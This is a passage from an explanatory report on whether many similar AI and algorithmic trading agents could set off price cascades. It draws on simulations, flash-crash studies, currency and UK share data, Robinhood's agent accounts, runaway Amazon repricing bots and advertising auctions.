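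Timing matters because bids need time to return. Suppose a group of agents would push a price down by 8 cents if they all sold in the same minute, and that new bids undo half of any fall before the next minute. If a quarter of the agents sell in each of four minutes, the price is down by 2 cents at first, then 3, 3.5 and 3.75. The same sales cause less than half the fall. More generally, if bids undo a fraction f of the fall between periods, then spreading the sales over H periods shrinks the deepest fall to

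[1 − (1−f)^H] / (f·H)

of its original size, as Kohli shows. If no new bids arrive, f is zero, and the price ends 8 cents down however patiently the agents sell.

Kohli also compared two simulated versions of an automated adviser with identical views about the market. One checked its risk limits every day and traded at once. The other reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The worst five-day falls caused by the daily version were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by the staggered version. The size of this effect is uncertain because each estimate rests on three simulation runs. The staggered version also traded only after larger changes in a portfolio, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

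A cascade runs faster when the agents decide more often. At k = 0.8, ten rounds of selling turn a 2% fall into one of about 9%. If the agents decided every second, this would take ten seconds, too little time for a person to judge whether the asset had become cheap. It would take ten hours if they decided hourly, which would give value traders time to step in.

### How variety can make a crash easier

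Giving agents different selling points is not always safer than giving them all the same one, as a sociological model of riots illustrates. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes 100 people in a square, each of whom joins a riot once the number of others rioting reaches that person's threshold. Suppose the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If all 100 people instead have a threshold of 50, the average threshold is almost the same, but nobody starts a riot.

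Stop-loss orders can behave the same way. Suppose a share trades at $100 and 100 agents each have a stop-loss. Each sale lowers the price by 10 cents, and no buyers step in. The table compares three ways of setting their trigger prices.

| Stop-loss levels | Final price after a 10-cent dip | Final price after a $5 fall |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 cents, from $99.90 to $90.00 | $89.90 | $85.00 |
| All at $95.00 | $99.90 | $85.00 |
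| Every 20 cents, from $99.80 to $80.00 | $99.90 | $90.10 |

With levels 10 cents apart, each sale lowers the price just enough to trigger the next, so a tiny dip sets off all 100. Identical levels at $95 are safer against small shocks, but all 100 still trigger once the price reaches $95. Levels 20 cents apart do best overall, because each sale moves the price only halfway to the next level. The loop gain is therefore 0.5, and the $5 fall roughly doubles, as the formula predicts.

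So the spacing of the levels matters relative to price impact, which can change. If bids thin out until each sale moves the price by 20 cents, levels that were safely spaced are now close enough for every sale to trigger the next.

Granovetter found a similar pattern when thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. With a standard deviation below about 12.2, no more than about six people rioted. Just above that point, nearly 100 did, and the number then fell as the thresholds became more varied.

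But such chains are fragile. If Granovetter's person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would stop at one person. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that a little randomness can keep the cascade going. In their model, people mostly follow their thresholds but occasionally act too early or too late. Someone who acts early can fill a gap in the chain, or start a cascade in a group where nobody has a threshold of zero. In a market, an agent that sometimes sells without a clear trigger could have the same effect, and so could ordinary small price movements.

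Neither riot model includes people who become more likely to calm the crowd as it grows. Value traders do roughly that in a market, so the stop-loss example shows what can happen when they are missing or out of money.

### Markets where the mix of strategies changes

Traders can also abandon a strategy that is losing money. In a model by the economists Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi, a fixed number of traders switch between value trading and trend following. The strategies' relative profits influence their choice, as *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) explains, and the traders also tend to follow the crowd.

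*Critical Overview of Agent-Based Models for Economics* (2011) reports that value traders are usually the majority in this model. Occasionally, trend followers become more common and create bubbles and crashes. *Econophysics of Stock and Foreign Currency Exchange Markets* emphasises that the turbulence passes because traders can return to value trading. An AI agent with a fixed strategy could not make this switch unless its owner intervened.

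The model alternates between calm and turbulence, as real markets do. But when *Price Drops, Fluctuations, and Correlation in a Multi-Agent Model of Stock Markets* re-ran it with 500 traders, the effects of past volatility faded faster than they do in real price data.

Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, simulated a market with one stock and one bond, where each step lasts about a day. The traders are value investors, trend followers and "noise traders", who buy and sell mostly at random. Each strategy stays fixed but its wealth changes, so strategies that make money have more to invest in the next step.

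Over 200 simulated years, changes in the three groups' wealth accounted for 79% of the variation in volatility, but only 33% of the variation in the gap between price and value. Volatility tended to be higher when trend followers had more money and lower when value investors did. The worst bursts of volatility came when value investors suddenly lost money while trend followers were still rich, because the value investors then had too little money to steady the price as they normally did. Value investors could borrow to hold shares worth up to eight times their own capital, which probably made their losses more abrupt.

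On average, the mix drifted towards a balance in which all three strategies earned the same return, but this took more than a century, and chance gains and losses kept pushing the mix away from that balance. Scholl and colleagues also found that trend following became less profitable as more money went into it, whereas Mizuta and Yagi found the reverse. It is therefore unclear whether falling profits would limit the number of trend followers before they became dangerous.

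Variety can also shrink as traders learn. In a simulated market built by the economist Blake LeBaron, a drop in the variety of strategies usually came before a crash, according to *Homogenous behaviour imperils markets*, an article for institutional investors. Traders may not notice the loss of variety. Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang (2025), in *Trading in Crowded Markets*, modelled traders who misjudge how many others share their strategy, and concluded that crowded markets are prone to abrupt crashes. In their model, traders trade more aggressively when they underestimate the crowding.

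*Strategic Homogeneity in Trading* (Liu, Miao, Wang and Wang, 2025) argues more directly that converging strategies amplify volatility and make "mini-crashes" more likely. Visual Sectors' commentary *Can LLM-Based Trading Systems Increase Market Volatility?* (2026) cites the paper to support the idea that language models could destabilise markets. But the commentary reports only the paper's conclusion, not its assumptions, so the citation adds little to the case.

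The most dangerous kind of similarity differs between simulations. In *Homogeneous AI Traders, Endogenous Liquidity, and Phase Reversals in Tail Risk*, making agents more alike almost always increased crowding but did not always increase extreme losses. When agents learned quickly and their orders moved prices a lot, shared limits on risk made them all cut their holdings as volatility rose, which reduced the worst losses. Shared signals prolonged periods of stress and shared learning rules made these periods more frequent, while shared risk models had little effect on their own. In Kohli's simulation, by contrast, automatic risk rules were the main cause of market-wide selling.

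Kohli isolated how far the agents' trades moved prices, while the other study measured extreme losses. This difference may explain part of the disagreement. An agent that sells early may avoid a large loss and still push the price down for everyone else.

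## Did earlier trading algorithms crowd together, and did markets suffer?

Trading programs behaved alike in at least some markets long before language models existed. Researchers who could see which trades came from algorithms found that these programs bought and sold together more than people or investment banks did. On average, this did no measurable harm, and it sometimes made prices more accurate. Much of the case for harm rests instead on thousands of price jumps that each lasted less than two seconds. One theory was that crowds of similar algorithms caused these jumps, but later studies traced many of them to single orders and thin order books.

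### Jumps too fast for people

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for extreme moves that were too quick for people to react to. They counted a move if the price changed at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such moves, or about a dozen per trading day. Crashes and upward spikes were about equally common, and some lasted only 25 milliseconds.

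The researchers then measured how often jumps of each size occurred. Jumps lasting more than a second fitted a power law, a pattern common in financial markets in which doubling the size of a move always makes it rarer by the same factor. The power law no longer fitted when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds. Even a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to notice a checkmate. Johnson and colleagues therefore concluded that people and machines set prices together on longer timescales, but machines alone set them on shorter ones.

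This comparison has two weaknesses. Because of the 1.5-second limit, all the jumps on the "human" side lasted between 1 and 1.5 seconds, which is hardly enough time for people to respond to one another. Longer jumps were also much rarer (about ten times as many lasted 100–200 milliseconds as lasted 900–1,000 milliseconds), and a small sample is easier to fit to a power law.

### How a crowd forms in the model

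To explain the change, Johnson and colleagues used a model in which N agents watch the same price. Every agent sees the last m price moves, recorded only as up or down, so with m = 3 there are eight possible histories. A strategy is a table that lists buy or sell for each history. Each agent has at least two strategies and follows the one that has performed best recently. If none has done well enough, the agent doesn't trade. The agents' combined orders move the price, and that move becomes part of the history they see next.

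There are 256 ways to fill in a table for eight histories, but many of these tables are nearly the same. Only 2^(m+1) strategies count as distinct in the model. With m = 3, there are 16: eight unrelated strategies and the exact opposite of each. If 1,000 agents share 16 strategies, each strategy has more than 60 users on average. The agents crowd together without copying each other because there are far fewer distinct strategies than agents.

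The typical swing in the agents' net orders is the standard deviation, counting each agent's order as one unit. When agents greatly outnumber strategies and each agent holds two, this swing is at least

N / √(3 × 2^(m+1)) × √(1 − 1/2^(2m+2))

For N = 1,000 and m = 3, the first part is 1,000/√48, or 144.3, and the second is 0.998, so the result is about 144. The upper limit is √2 times as large, or about 204. If the 1,000 agents tossed coins instead, the typical swing would be √1,000, or about 32.

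| Agents | Typical swing, 16 shared strategies | Typical swing, coin-flippers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 144–204 | 32 |
| 2,000 | 288–407 | 45 |
| 4,000 | 576–815 | 63 |

Doubling the number of crowded agents doubles the swing, because every popular strategy gains twice as many followers, but doubling the number of coin-flippers raises it by only about 41%. Even at the lower limit, the crowded agents are equivalent to only about 48 independent traders, however many join. With 1,000 agents, this corresponds to a correlation of just 0.02 between any two.

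A longer memory removes the crowding. With m = 10 there are 2,048 strategies, or about two for every agent. A different approximate formula applies here, √N × √(1 − N/2^(m+1)), which gives a swing of about 23. This is smaller than the coin-flippers' swing because some agents follow opposite strategies and cancel each other's orders.

Johnson and colleagues reasoned that a program that must act within milliseconds has to be simple and can't use much past information, so its memory, m, is small and agents crowd together. Over longer periods, more information is available and people can override their programs, which keeps strategies varied. This link between speed and memory is plausible, but the researchers assumed it and did not observe how many strategies real programs were using.

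The model can also produce a crash and rebound without any news. Suppose most agents' best strategies happen to favour selling after three falls in a row. When three falls occur, these agents sell and the price drops again. The last three moves are still all falls, so the agents sell again. Each round reduces the imbalance in the strategies' scores until the run ends. If a similar imbalance has built up in favour of buying after three rises, the price can then shoot back up.

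Adding the right agents shrinks these jumps in the model. Agents with random strategies reduce the swing by a factor of √2 at most, from 204 to 144 in the example. Johnson and colleagues expected agents whose strategies oppose the most popular ones to make the jumps about ten times smaller. Someone who knew in detail which strategies the agents hold could avoid a jump altogether by adding a few well-chosen agents. These results are theoretical, though. In a real market, a regulator would first have to find out which strategies were popular, and firms keep their strategies secret.

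In a University of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson said that algorithms adopting the same behaviour formed a "cyber mob" that attacked part of the market. The evidence did not justify that much confidence, because the price records did not identify who traded and the researchers had acknowledged in 2012 that other explanations might fit.

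### One order and a thin book

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, found another explanation in the rules that link US exchanges. An exchange generally may not fill an order at a worse price than the best one displayed at another exchange. However, the rule protects only the best price at each exchange, not the bids behind it. A trader in a hurry can use an intermarket sweep order, which one exchange fills immediately without checking the others. The trader must also send orders to take the best prices at the other exchanges.

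Suppose exchanges A and B each show a best bid of $50.00 for 100 shares. Below that price, A has bids for 100 shares at $49.60 and 100 at $49.20, while B has bids for 500 at $49.98. A trader sends a sweep order for 300 shares to A and another for 100 to B. The order at B satisfies the rule. The order at A uses up all three bids and ends at $49.20, a fall of 1.6%, although buyers at B would have paid $49.98 for the last 200 shares.

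Golub and colleagues studied 5,140 jumps that met the same criterion, from September to November 2008 and May 2010, turbulent months chosen because they had the most jumps. In about 68% of the jumps, all the trades that pushed the price away from the best quotes carried the sweep-order label. Another 5% happened when an exchange sent part of an ordinary order elsewhere and filled the rest from its own thin order book. The researchers could not classify the remaining 27.5%.

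In one case, on 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell by $1.89, or 1.6%, in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. The fall consisted of 58 trades, and the last 57 carried the sweep label. A single seller can therefore cause ten or more price changes in a row, because one order can trade against successively lower bids. But the label doesn't identify the sender, so several firms could have sent sweep orders at the same moment.

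Johnson and colleagues had argued that a rule about crashes could not explain the jumps, because upward spikes were just as common. That argument doesn't apply to the order-protection rule, which works the same way for buying and selling. Golub and colleagues still suspected high-frequency traders, because the jumps were so fast and ordinary investors cannot send sweep orders. If they were right, fast firms caused the jumps, but the firms didn't have to be similar to do so.

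Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) tested the crowding theory more directly in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*. If many small sales by competing programs cause a crash, the best bid should fall in many small steps, rather than the one large step expected when a single sale causes most of the drop. They found 5,529 jumps in S&P 500 shares during 2007 and 2008. A single step moved the price by at least 0.5% in 57% of crashes and 60% of spikes, and was large enough to pass the 0.8% threshold on its own in 40% of crashes and 45% of spikes.

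Braun and colleagues concluded that single market orders, which people as well as algorithms could have sent, dominated most jumps. Their data recorded times only to the nearest second, so they had to include jumps lasting up to two seconds, and they called for the study to be repeated with finer data. About a quarter of the jumps had almost reversed after one trade, but about 30% had still regained less than a fifth of the move dozens of trades later, so the falls among them were not flash crashes.

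Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, repeated the analysis with much finer data on 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two later years, finding 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 jumps happened on a single day, 28 January, mostly in American Airlines shares. The researchers linked that day's jumps to a short squeeze, in which traders who have bet against a share rush to buy it back.

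Large single steps remained common, with between 40% and 62% of jumps in each of the three periods including a step of more than 0.5%. However, the largest steps tended to follow only small amounts of trading, and the spread was usually widening before the jump began. This suggests that the orders were ordinary in size, and that they moved the price so far probably because traders had already cancelled waiting orders, as in the depleted order book described earlier.

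These studies show that a very fast jump need not come from many algorithms reacting to each other. They do not rule out crowding in the large minority of jumps without a dominant step. They also do not test Johnson's model, which might describe some markets even if it does not explain most of these jumps.

### Who took the bids away?

Henrichs and colleagues argued that it doesn't matter whether high-frequency traders, other algorithms or people cause the jumps, since anyone can cancel an order. But their data did not identify traders, so they could not check whether many similar programs had cancelled together. If many had, the shortage of bids would itself be a result of crowding.

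Suppose ten programs supply the bids for a share and each is absent 10% of the time. All ten will be missing at only one moment in ten billion if they withdraw for unrelated reasons, but at one moment in ten if they all withdraw on the same signal, such as a sudden fall in index futures. A modest sale then could cause a large drop. In Braun's test, the drop would appear to be caused by a single order, because the record of trades would not show the programs that had withdrawn.

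Golub and colleagues found some evidence of such withdrawals. In 38% of the jumps they studied, the best quotes on display vanished without anyone trading against them, but they could not tell whether one program or many had cancelled. Henrichs and colleagues found that jumps were most common soon after the market opened at 9:30 a.m. and after it closed at 4 p.m. Order books are often thin at those times anyway, which could explain those jumps without programs all reacting to the same warning.

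Other researchers have used data on different types of trader. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms*, found no evidence that high-frequency traders triggered extreme price jumps, but found that they made the jumps worse by adding to the imbalance between buying and selling. The results depended strongly on the method used to identify jumps. An earlier study of 74 Nasdaq shares, *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events* (Desagre, Laly and colleagues, 2019), found the traders' behaviour during 1.5-second crashes ambiguous.

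The FCA studied similar jumps in UK shares between January 2014 and June 2015 and found that, on average, "hybrid" firms appeared to drive them by trading aggressively in the direction of the move. These firms trade mainly for clients, though some use technology like that of high-frequency traders. A fast jump may therefore start with a client's decision to sell, even if a program carries out the sale.

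### Algorithms in the currency market

In *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues measured how similar trading algorithms were, using data from EBS, an electronic platform where banks and some funds trade currencies. EBS recorded whether a person or a computer entered each order. The researchers analysed trades between euros, dollars and yen in 2006 and 2007. By the end of 2007, computers took part in about 60% of euro-dollar and dollar-yen trading and 80% of euro-yen trading.

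The researchers could not see the programs' strategies, so they looked at who traded with whom. Two programs that are both buying euros cannot trade with each other. The more alike programs are, the less they should trade among themselves, and identical programs running at the same speed would never trade with each other.

Suppose people who accept a waiting order trade three times as much with other people as with computers. If the platform matched traders at random, computers that accept waiting orders would also trade three times as much with people as with other computers. If they actually trade 4.5 times as much with people, dividing 4.5 by 3 gives 1.5. Any result above 1 means that computers traded with each other less than they would have under random matching.

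| Currency pair | Average daily result | Days below 1, out of 498 |
|---|---|---|
| Euro-dollar | 1.45 | 0 |
| Dollar-yen | 1.26 | 15 |
| Euro-yen | 1.69 | 4 |

The evidence that the programs were more alike than the people is consistent but indirect. Chaboud and colleagues acknowledged in a 2013 version covering more years that a result above 1 also means people traded less with each other than expected. Similar strategies among people could in principle cause the same pattern. The researchers thought similar programs were the more likely explanation, partly because the result was highest for euro-yen, where many programs were probably pursuing the same kind of profit.

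That profit came from triangular arbitrage, which exploits mismatches between three exchange rates. If a euro costs $1.40 and a dollar costs 115 yen, a euro should cost 161 yen. If it trades at 161.2 yen, a program can sell euros for yen, exchange the yen for dollars and buy back slightly more euros than it started with. When many programs do this at once, their almost identical trades close the gap between the prices. Opportunities to earn at least 0.01% this way existed about 0.5% of the time in 2003 and 2004, but only 0.03% of the time in 2007. The 2013 analysis found that such opportunities became rarer when the programs' strategies were more alike.

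Similarity among trading algorithms looked more dangerous on 16 August 2007, when the yen rose sharply against the dollar around 6 a.m. and again around noon, New York time. During both moves, computers as a group aggressively sold dollars and bought yen, mostly from people. Orders initiated by people were split almost evenly between buying and selling dollars. After noon, people began to buy dollars, and part of the move reversed.

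Many observers blamed the sudden end of a popular strategy, the carry trade, in which investors borrow yen at low interest and invest the money in other currencies. When they rush to repay their loans, they all have to buy yen. If many programs were using this strategy, they would have bought yen at the same time. But the programs may only have automated a strategy that was already risky. In October 1998, before the platform allowed algorithmic trading, the yen rose by about 7% in one day during a similar rush.

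Volatile days might attract more algorithmic trading, so a correlation between the two would not show whether algorithms made currencies more volatile in general. To isolate the effect of algorithms, the researchers used the share of trading floors equipped for algorithmic trading. Setting up this equipment probably takes months, so the share could not respond to one day's volatility. With this correction, all the estimates suggested that more algorithmic trading reduced volatility, though most were too uncertain to rule out no effect. For the euro-dollar rate, a typical monthly increase in computer participation was associated with a fall in annual volatility from about 6.8% to 6.7%.

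This test measures the amount of algorithmic trading, not how similar the algorithms were. The 2013 analysis examined similarity more directly and found no significant link to short-lived price errors. In the published version, *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014) concluded that correlated strategies did not appear to harm the market, "at least not on average". An average over several years could hide a few damaging episodes like the one in August 2007.

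### High-frequency traders in UK shares

*Interactions among High-Frequency Traders* (Benos, Brugler and colleagues, 2016) used data that identified individual firms. It compared the ten largest specialist high-frequency firms in the data with the ten largest investment banks. The data covered about 25 million trades in 92 leading UK shares on the London Stock Exchange from September to December 2012. It did not separate out the banks' high-frequency desks, so some of the banks' trading may also have been high-frequency.

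The researchers estimated how each firm's trading depended on the previous ten trades in the same share. When one high-frequency firm bought aggressively, by accepting waiting offers to sell, others tended to follow soon afterwards. They estimated that if each of the ten firms had just bought 100 shares, the group would buy about 50 more at the next trade. The investment banks showed little of this pattern. High-frequency firms also tended to build up or reduce their holdings together, whereas banks tended to buy when another bank sold.

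This pattern could mean that the firms were copying each other or that they were responding to the same news at slightly different speeds. To see whether the similar trading did harm, the researchers looked at what happened to prices afterwards. If a price stayed where the firms' combined trades had pushed it, the firms had probably helped the market absorb news, but if it moved back, they had pushed it too far.

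For each minute, Benos and colleagues counted how many of the ten firms were net aggressive buyers and how many were net aggressive sellers, then halved the difference to get a score. The score runs from −5, when all ten are selling, to +5, when all ten are buying. Seven buyers and three sellers give a score of +2. For a given balance of buying and selling, each extra point went with a price rise of about 0.2 standard deviations of one-minute returns.

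That extra price change did not reverse over the next five minutes. When investment banks traded alike, prices later partly reversed. The banks traded less alike than the high-frequency firms, but their similar trading appears to have distorted prices more. Benos and colleagues concluded that high-frequency firms traded together because they had the same correct information. Their results are good evidence against regular overshooting within minutes, but a five-minute test would miss a price that stayed wrong for an hour. Four months of data may also contain too few moments of severe stress to show what happens in a crash.

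When high-frequency firms trade alike, a market can run short of buyers even if the firms are well informed. If they all want to sell, an investor with a large holding to sell may find none of them willing to buy. Benos and colleagues suggested that this could help explain why large investors' costs rise when high-frequency firms switch to trading in the same direction as those investors.

Two studies that Benos and colleagues discussed are more reassuring. Boehmer, Li and Saar (2016) found that shares were less volatile when high-frequency strategies were more correlated, probably because the firms were making markets more efficiently. Anand and Venkataraman (2016) found that market makers on the Toronto Stock Exchange tended to supply liquidity at the same times, but more so in calm markets than in volatile ones. If shared alarm had been the main reason, this pattern should have been strongest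 when volatility was high.

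## Where are many similar AI agents already trading, bidding or buying?

AI agents already place real orders in shares, options and crypto, but in late 2026 the ones that can be counted control very little money. Robinhood, a US brokerage which publishes some figures, had more than 150,000 agent accounts by September, and together they held about $1 of every $1,600 on its platform.

A cascade in any market requires three conditions. One agent's action must change a price or another signal that other agents see. Those agents must react before anyone corrects the change, and their reactions must push the price or signal further in the same direction. Financial markets can meet all three conditions, and so can online shops where programs set prices based on each other's prices. Advertising auctions and shopping agents mostly fail to meet at least one.

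### Agents that place orders for ordinary investors

In May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents built elsewhere (Robinhood, 2026). The customer puts money into a separate account, and the agent can trade with it without asking about each order. Robinhood does not supervise or audit these agents. At first the agents could trade only shares, but Robinhood soon added options.

In September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents inside its own app for people who could not set one up themselves. The customer chooses a language model and describes a strategy in ordinary words. By default, the customer must approve each trade, but they can turn this setting off. The setting matters in a cascade because an agent that needs approval can sell only as fast as its owner responds.

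The Information's *What AI Trading Agents Are Up to on Robinhood* (2026) reported more than 70,000 agent accounts in early July. That number had doubled by late September, but still only about 0.5% of Robinhood's customers had an agent account. The accounts held just over $250 million in total in October, according to a Chinese translation of the company's call with investors, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is probably less than $2,000 per account on average.

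How much the agents trade is less clear. Robinhood reported that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, described this as agents "transacting", but using a tool can also mean looking up a price or checking a portfolio. The total is about 200 uses per account per day, so most uses are probably not trades. A Robinhood executive told The Information that some customers seemed to use their agents mainly for research.

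Other brokerages offer something similar. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* lists Webull, Public and eToro, along with a service for agents that the crypto exchange Coinbase announced in June. It does not list older firms such as Schwab and E*TRADE.

Customers of Composer, another US service, can describe a strategy to a language model, which turns it into fixed rules. A simple program then trades by those rules, so the language model does not need to make the daily decisions. Customers can also copy strategies that others have shared, so two accounts may run exactly the same rules.

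Far more people use AI for advice than let it trade. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions. If a chatbot wrongly advises thousands of people to sell, many may still do so, but they will read the advice at different times and some will ignore it.

### Crypto, prediction markets and professional funds

Crypto exchanges are easy for agents to use because they never close and accept orders directly from software. In late 2025, the research company Nof1 ran a public contest called Alpha Arena, in which six language models each traded crypto futures with $10,000, using the same instructions and market data. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost more than 60%.

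The spread of results suggests that different models can trade very differently on the same inputs. But the models could borrow heavily, which turns small differences in timing into large differences in profit, and one short contest is not enough to separate skill from luck. The contest also had only one copy of each model, so it could not show what happens when thousands of accounts use the same one.

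Crypto markets most clearly meet the conditions for a cascade. Prices are public, programs react within seconds, and margin rules like those behind the October 2025 crash force borrowers to sell as prices fall. Many agents holding the same position with borrowed money would add to that selling.

In prediction markets such as Polymarket, people and programs buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Saguillo and colleagues estimated in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) that traders had made about $40 million on Polymarket in a year by exploiting inconsistent prices. A program following fixed rules can make such trades, so we can learn little from the estimate about language-model agents.

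Suppose a large sale pushes a contract from 60 cents to 40 cents. An agent that still puts the chance of the event at 60% will buy, which stops the fall. An agent that treats the market price as evidence may infer that the seller has new information, lower its estimate and sell. So whether prediction markets meet the third condition depends on how agents interpret the price. The known payout limits how long the price can stay wrong, but it doesn't limit how far the price can move in the next minute.

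Professional funds control much more money but reveal less about how they use AI. In 2024, the hedge fund Bridgewater started a fund of about $2 billion that makes decisions mainly with machine learning, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It was about eight times the size of all Robinhood's agent accounts combined. In 2025, Man Group, another large investment firm, described a system that proposes trading ideas, writes the code and tests it on past data. People then decide whether to use the ideas. Both descriptions fit the British survey in which only 2% of respondents reported agents with broad autonomy. Outsiders cannot inspect these systems, and funds have good reasons to keep profitable ones secret.

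### How much could the agents move share prices?

An order from a Robinhood customer usually goes to a trading firm that pays Robinhood for it and often fills it from its own holdings. If the agents' purchases and sales roughly cancel out, the public price may hardly move. But if thousands of agents sell the same stock, the firm ends up with more shares than it wants and has to sell some, which lowers the public price.

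The agents are currently too small to move the whole market this way. US shares are worth tens of trillions of dollars, so $250 million is less than a thousandth of 1% of the total. The sell order at the centre of the 2010 flash crash was about 16 times as large. In Kohli's simulation, AI-managed accounts would have deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, but only if they had held 10% of the market.

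A small company might have only $5 million of its shares traded on a normal day. If agents had put 2% of their $250 million into it, their combined holding would equal a full day's trading, and trying to sell it all within a few minutes could exhaust the bids. Options can increase the risk further, because a small payment can give exposure to a much larger amount of shares, and the firm that sold the option may trade those shares to protect itself.

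The agents might also push prices in opposite directions. Robinhood's own examples include an agent that buys shares after an unusually large fall and sells when they recover, and another that rebalances a portfolio, which often means buying whatever has dropped. If many customers choose strategies like these, their agents will slow a fall as value traders do, but if most choose to follow trends or cut losses, the agents will deepen it.

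### Two programs and a $23 million book

Online sellers were using automatic pricing long before investors used language models, and even simple programs can send prices out of control. In April 2011, for example, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies cost about $35.

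Eisen worked out the rules by watching the prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times its rival bordeebook's, to be slightly cheaper. Bordeebook then set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered it, which would explain the markup.

Each full round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, a rise of nearly 27% a day. The table shows how these rules change the price of a book that starts at $100.

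| Day | Profnath's price | Bordeebook's price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $127 |
| 2 | $127 | $161 |
| 3 | $161 | $204 |
| 11 | $1,078 | $1,370 |
| 31 | $125,300 | $159,200 |
| 52 | $18.5 million | $23.5 million |

The real price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97.

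This case meets all three conditions. Each program changed a price that the other could see, nobody stepped in for weeks, and each rise led to another. But the programs used different strategies, with one always undercutting the other and the other always charging more. The prices ran away because the product of the two multipliers was more than 1. If bordeebook had added only 0.1%, the product would have been just below 1 and both prices would have drifted down. Checking whether the two agents used the same strategy would not have detected this danger.

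There was also almost no damage, because nobody had to buy the book. In a financial market, a stop-loss or a margin rule can force people to trade at a price that makes no sense.

Similar software caused a more costly failure in December 2014. A fault in RepricerExpress, a pricing program that many Amazon sellers in Britain used, cut the price of thousands of items to one penny for about an hour. Shoppers rushed to buy, and some small businesses lost a lot of stock. The prices fell because of one shared error rather than a cascade of sellers reacting to each other, which shows that a shared program can do serious damage without feedback.

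### Advertising auctions

When someone searches the web or opens a page, software may auction the advertising space. Most bidders are programs, and many advertisers let the advertising platform's own system bid for them, so those advertisers almost certainly share a model.

Bids repeatedly rose and crashed in an early version of these auctions. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) studied bids from 2002 and 2003 on Overture, a search-advertising company where advertisers paid exactly what they bid per click and could see and change their bids at any time. Prices often rose a cent at a time and then suddenly dropped.

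For example, suppose the top ad position brings 200 clicks and the second brings 100. A click is worth $10 to advertiser A and $4 to advertiser B, and a third advertiser always bids $2. A and B outbid each other by a cent at a time until A reaches $3.00. To retake the top position, B would have to bid $3.01 and would earn 200 × $0.99, or $198. If B bids $2.01 and takes second place instead, it earns 100 × $1.99, or $199. So B drops to $2.01, A follows to $2.02, and the two start outbidding each other again. The price of the top position has fallen by a third, although clicks are worth the same to each advertiser as before.

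Two things make this less likely today. Bidders usually can't see each other's bids, so they learn about a rival's move only from what they pay and how often they win. Many advertisers also give their bidding program a target, such as spending at most $20 per sale. When clicks become more expensive, a program with that target bids less, which pushes the price back down.

In simulations by Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), bidding programs that learned by trial and error settled on bids well below what the item was worth to them when the winner paid its own bid, but not when the winner paid the second-highest bid. This is a lasting price distortion that would cost the seller money, rather than a sudden crash, but it shows that a venue's rules can matter as much as the agents that use it.

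### Shopping agents

Robinhood's May announcement also included a credit card that lets an agent shop for its owner. One suggested use is to buy new trainers as soon as they cost less than $300. An agent with that instruction buys when the price falls and stops when it rises. A thousand of them might buy all the stock within seconds, but they would support a falling price rather than make it collapse.

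Microsoft researchers tested how such agents behave in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. Each customer agent received a request, such as a meal with certain dishes or a home repair. It searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them, compared their offers and paid for one. The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus the price.

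When the search tool returned the most suitable businesses, the best models scored close to the maximum. But every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. Replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as having a better offer.

This clearly shows agents behaving alike, even across models from different companies. If the result carried over to real shops, a fast seller could win most of the agents' business with a mediocre product. The experiment could not produce a cascade because the market was static and one customer's purchase did not change the prices later customers saw. If a real shop raised its prices as orders came in, purchases would change those prices, and agents that took high sales as a sign of quality would then have a reason to follow each other.

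### How alike are the trading agents likely to be?

Few companies make the leading language models, so many agents probably use the same one. Kohli reports that one provider handles about 80% of worldwide chatbot use, which gives two users picked at random about a 66% chance of sharing a provider. Business spending is less concentrated. Three providers took 88% of company spending on language models in 2025, and two dollars of that spending picked at random had about a 28% chance of going to the same provider.

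Kohli's estimate of about two independent investors used the consumer shares. Using the business shares raises it to 2.7, and even spreading customers evenly over a huge number of providers would raise it to only 3.5.

But neither set of shares measures trading agents. When Roberts saw a demonstration of Robinhood's app, it offered three models from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was free until the end of the year, giving customers a reason to choose the same model. The app's agents also start with the same sources of market data, though customers can pay for others.

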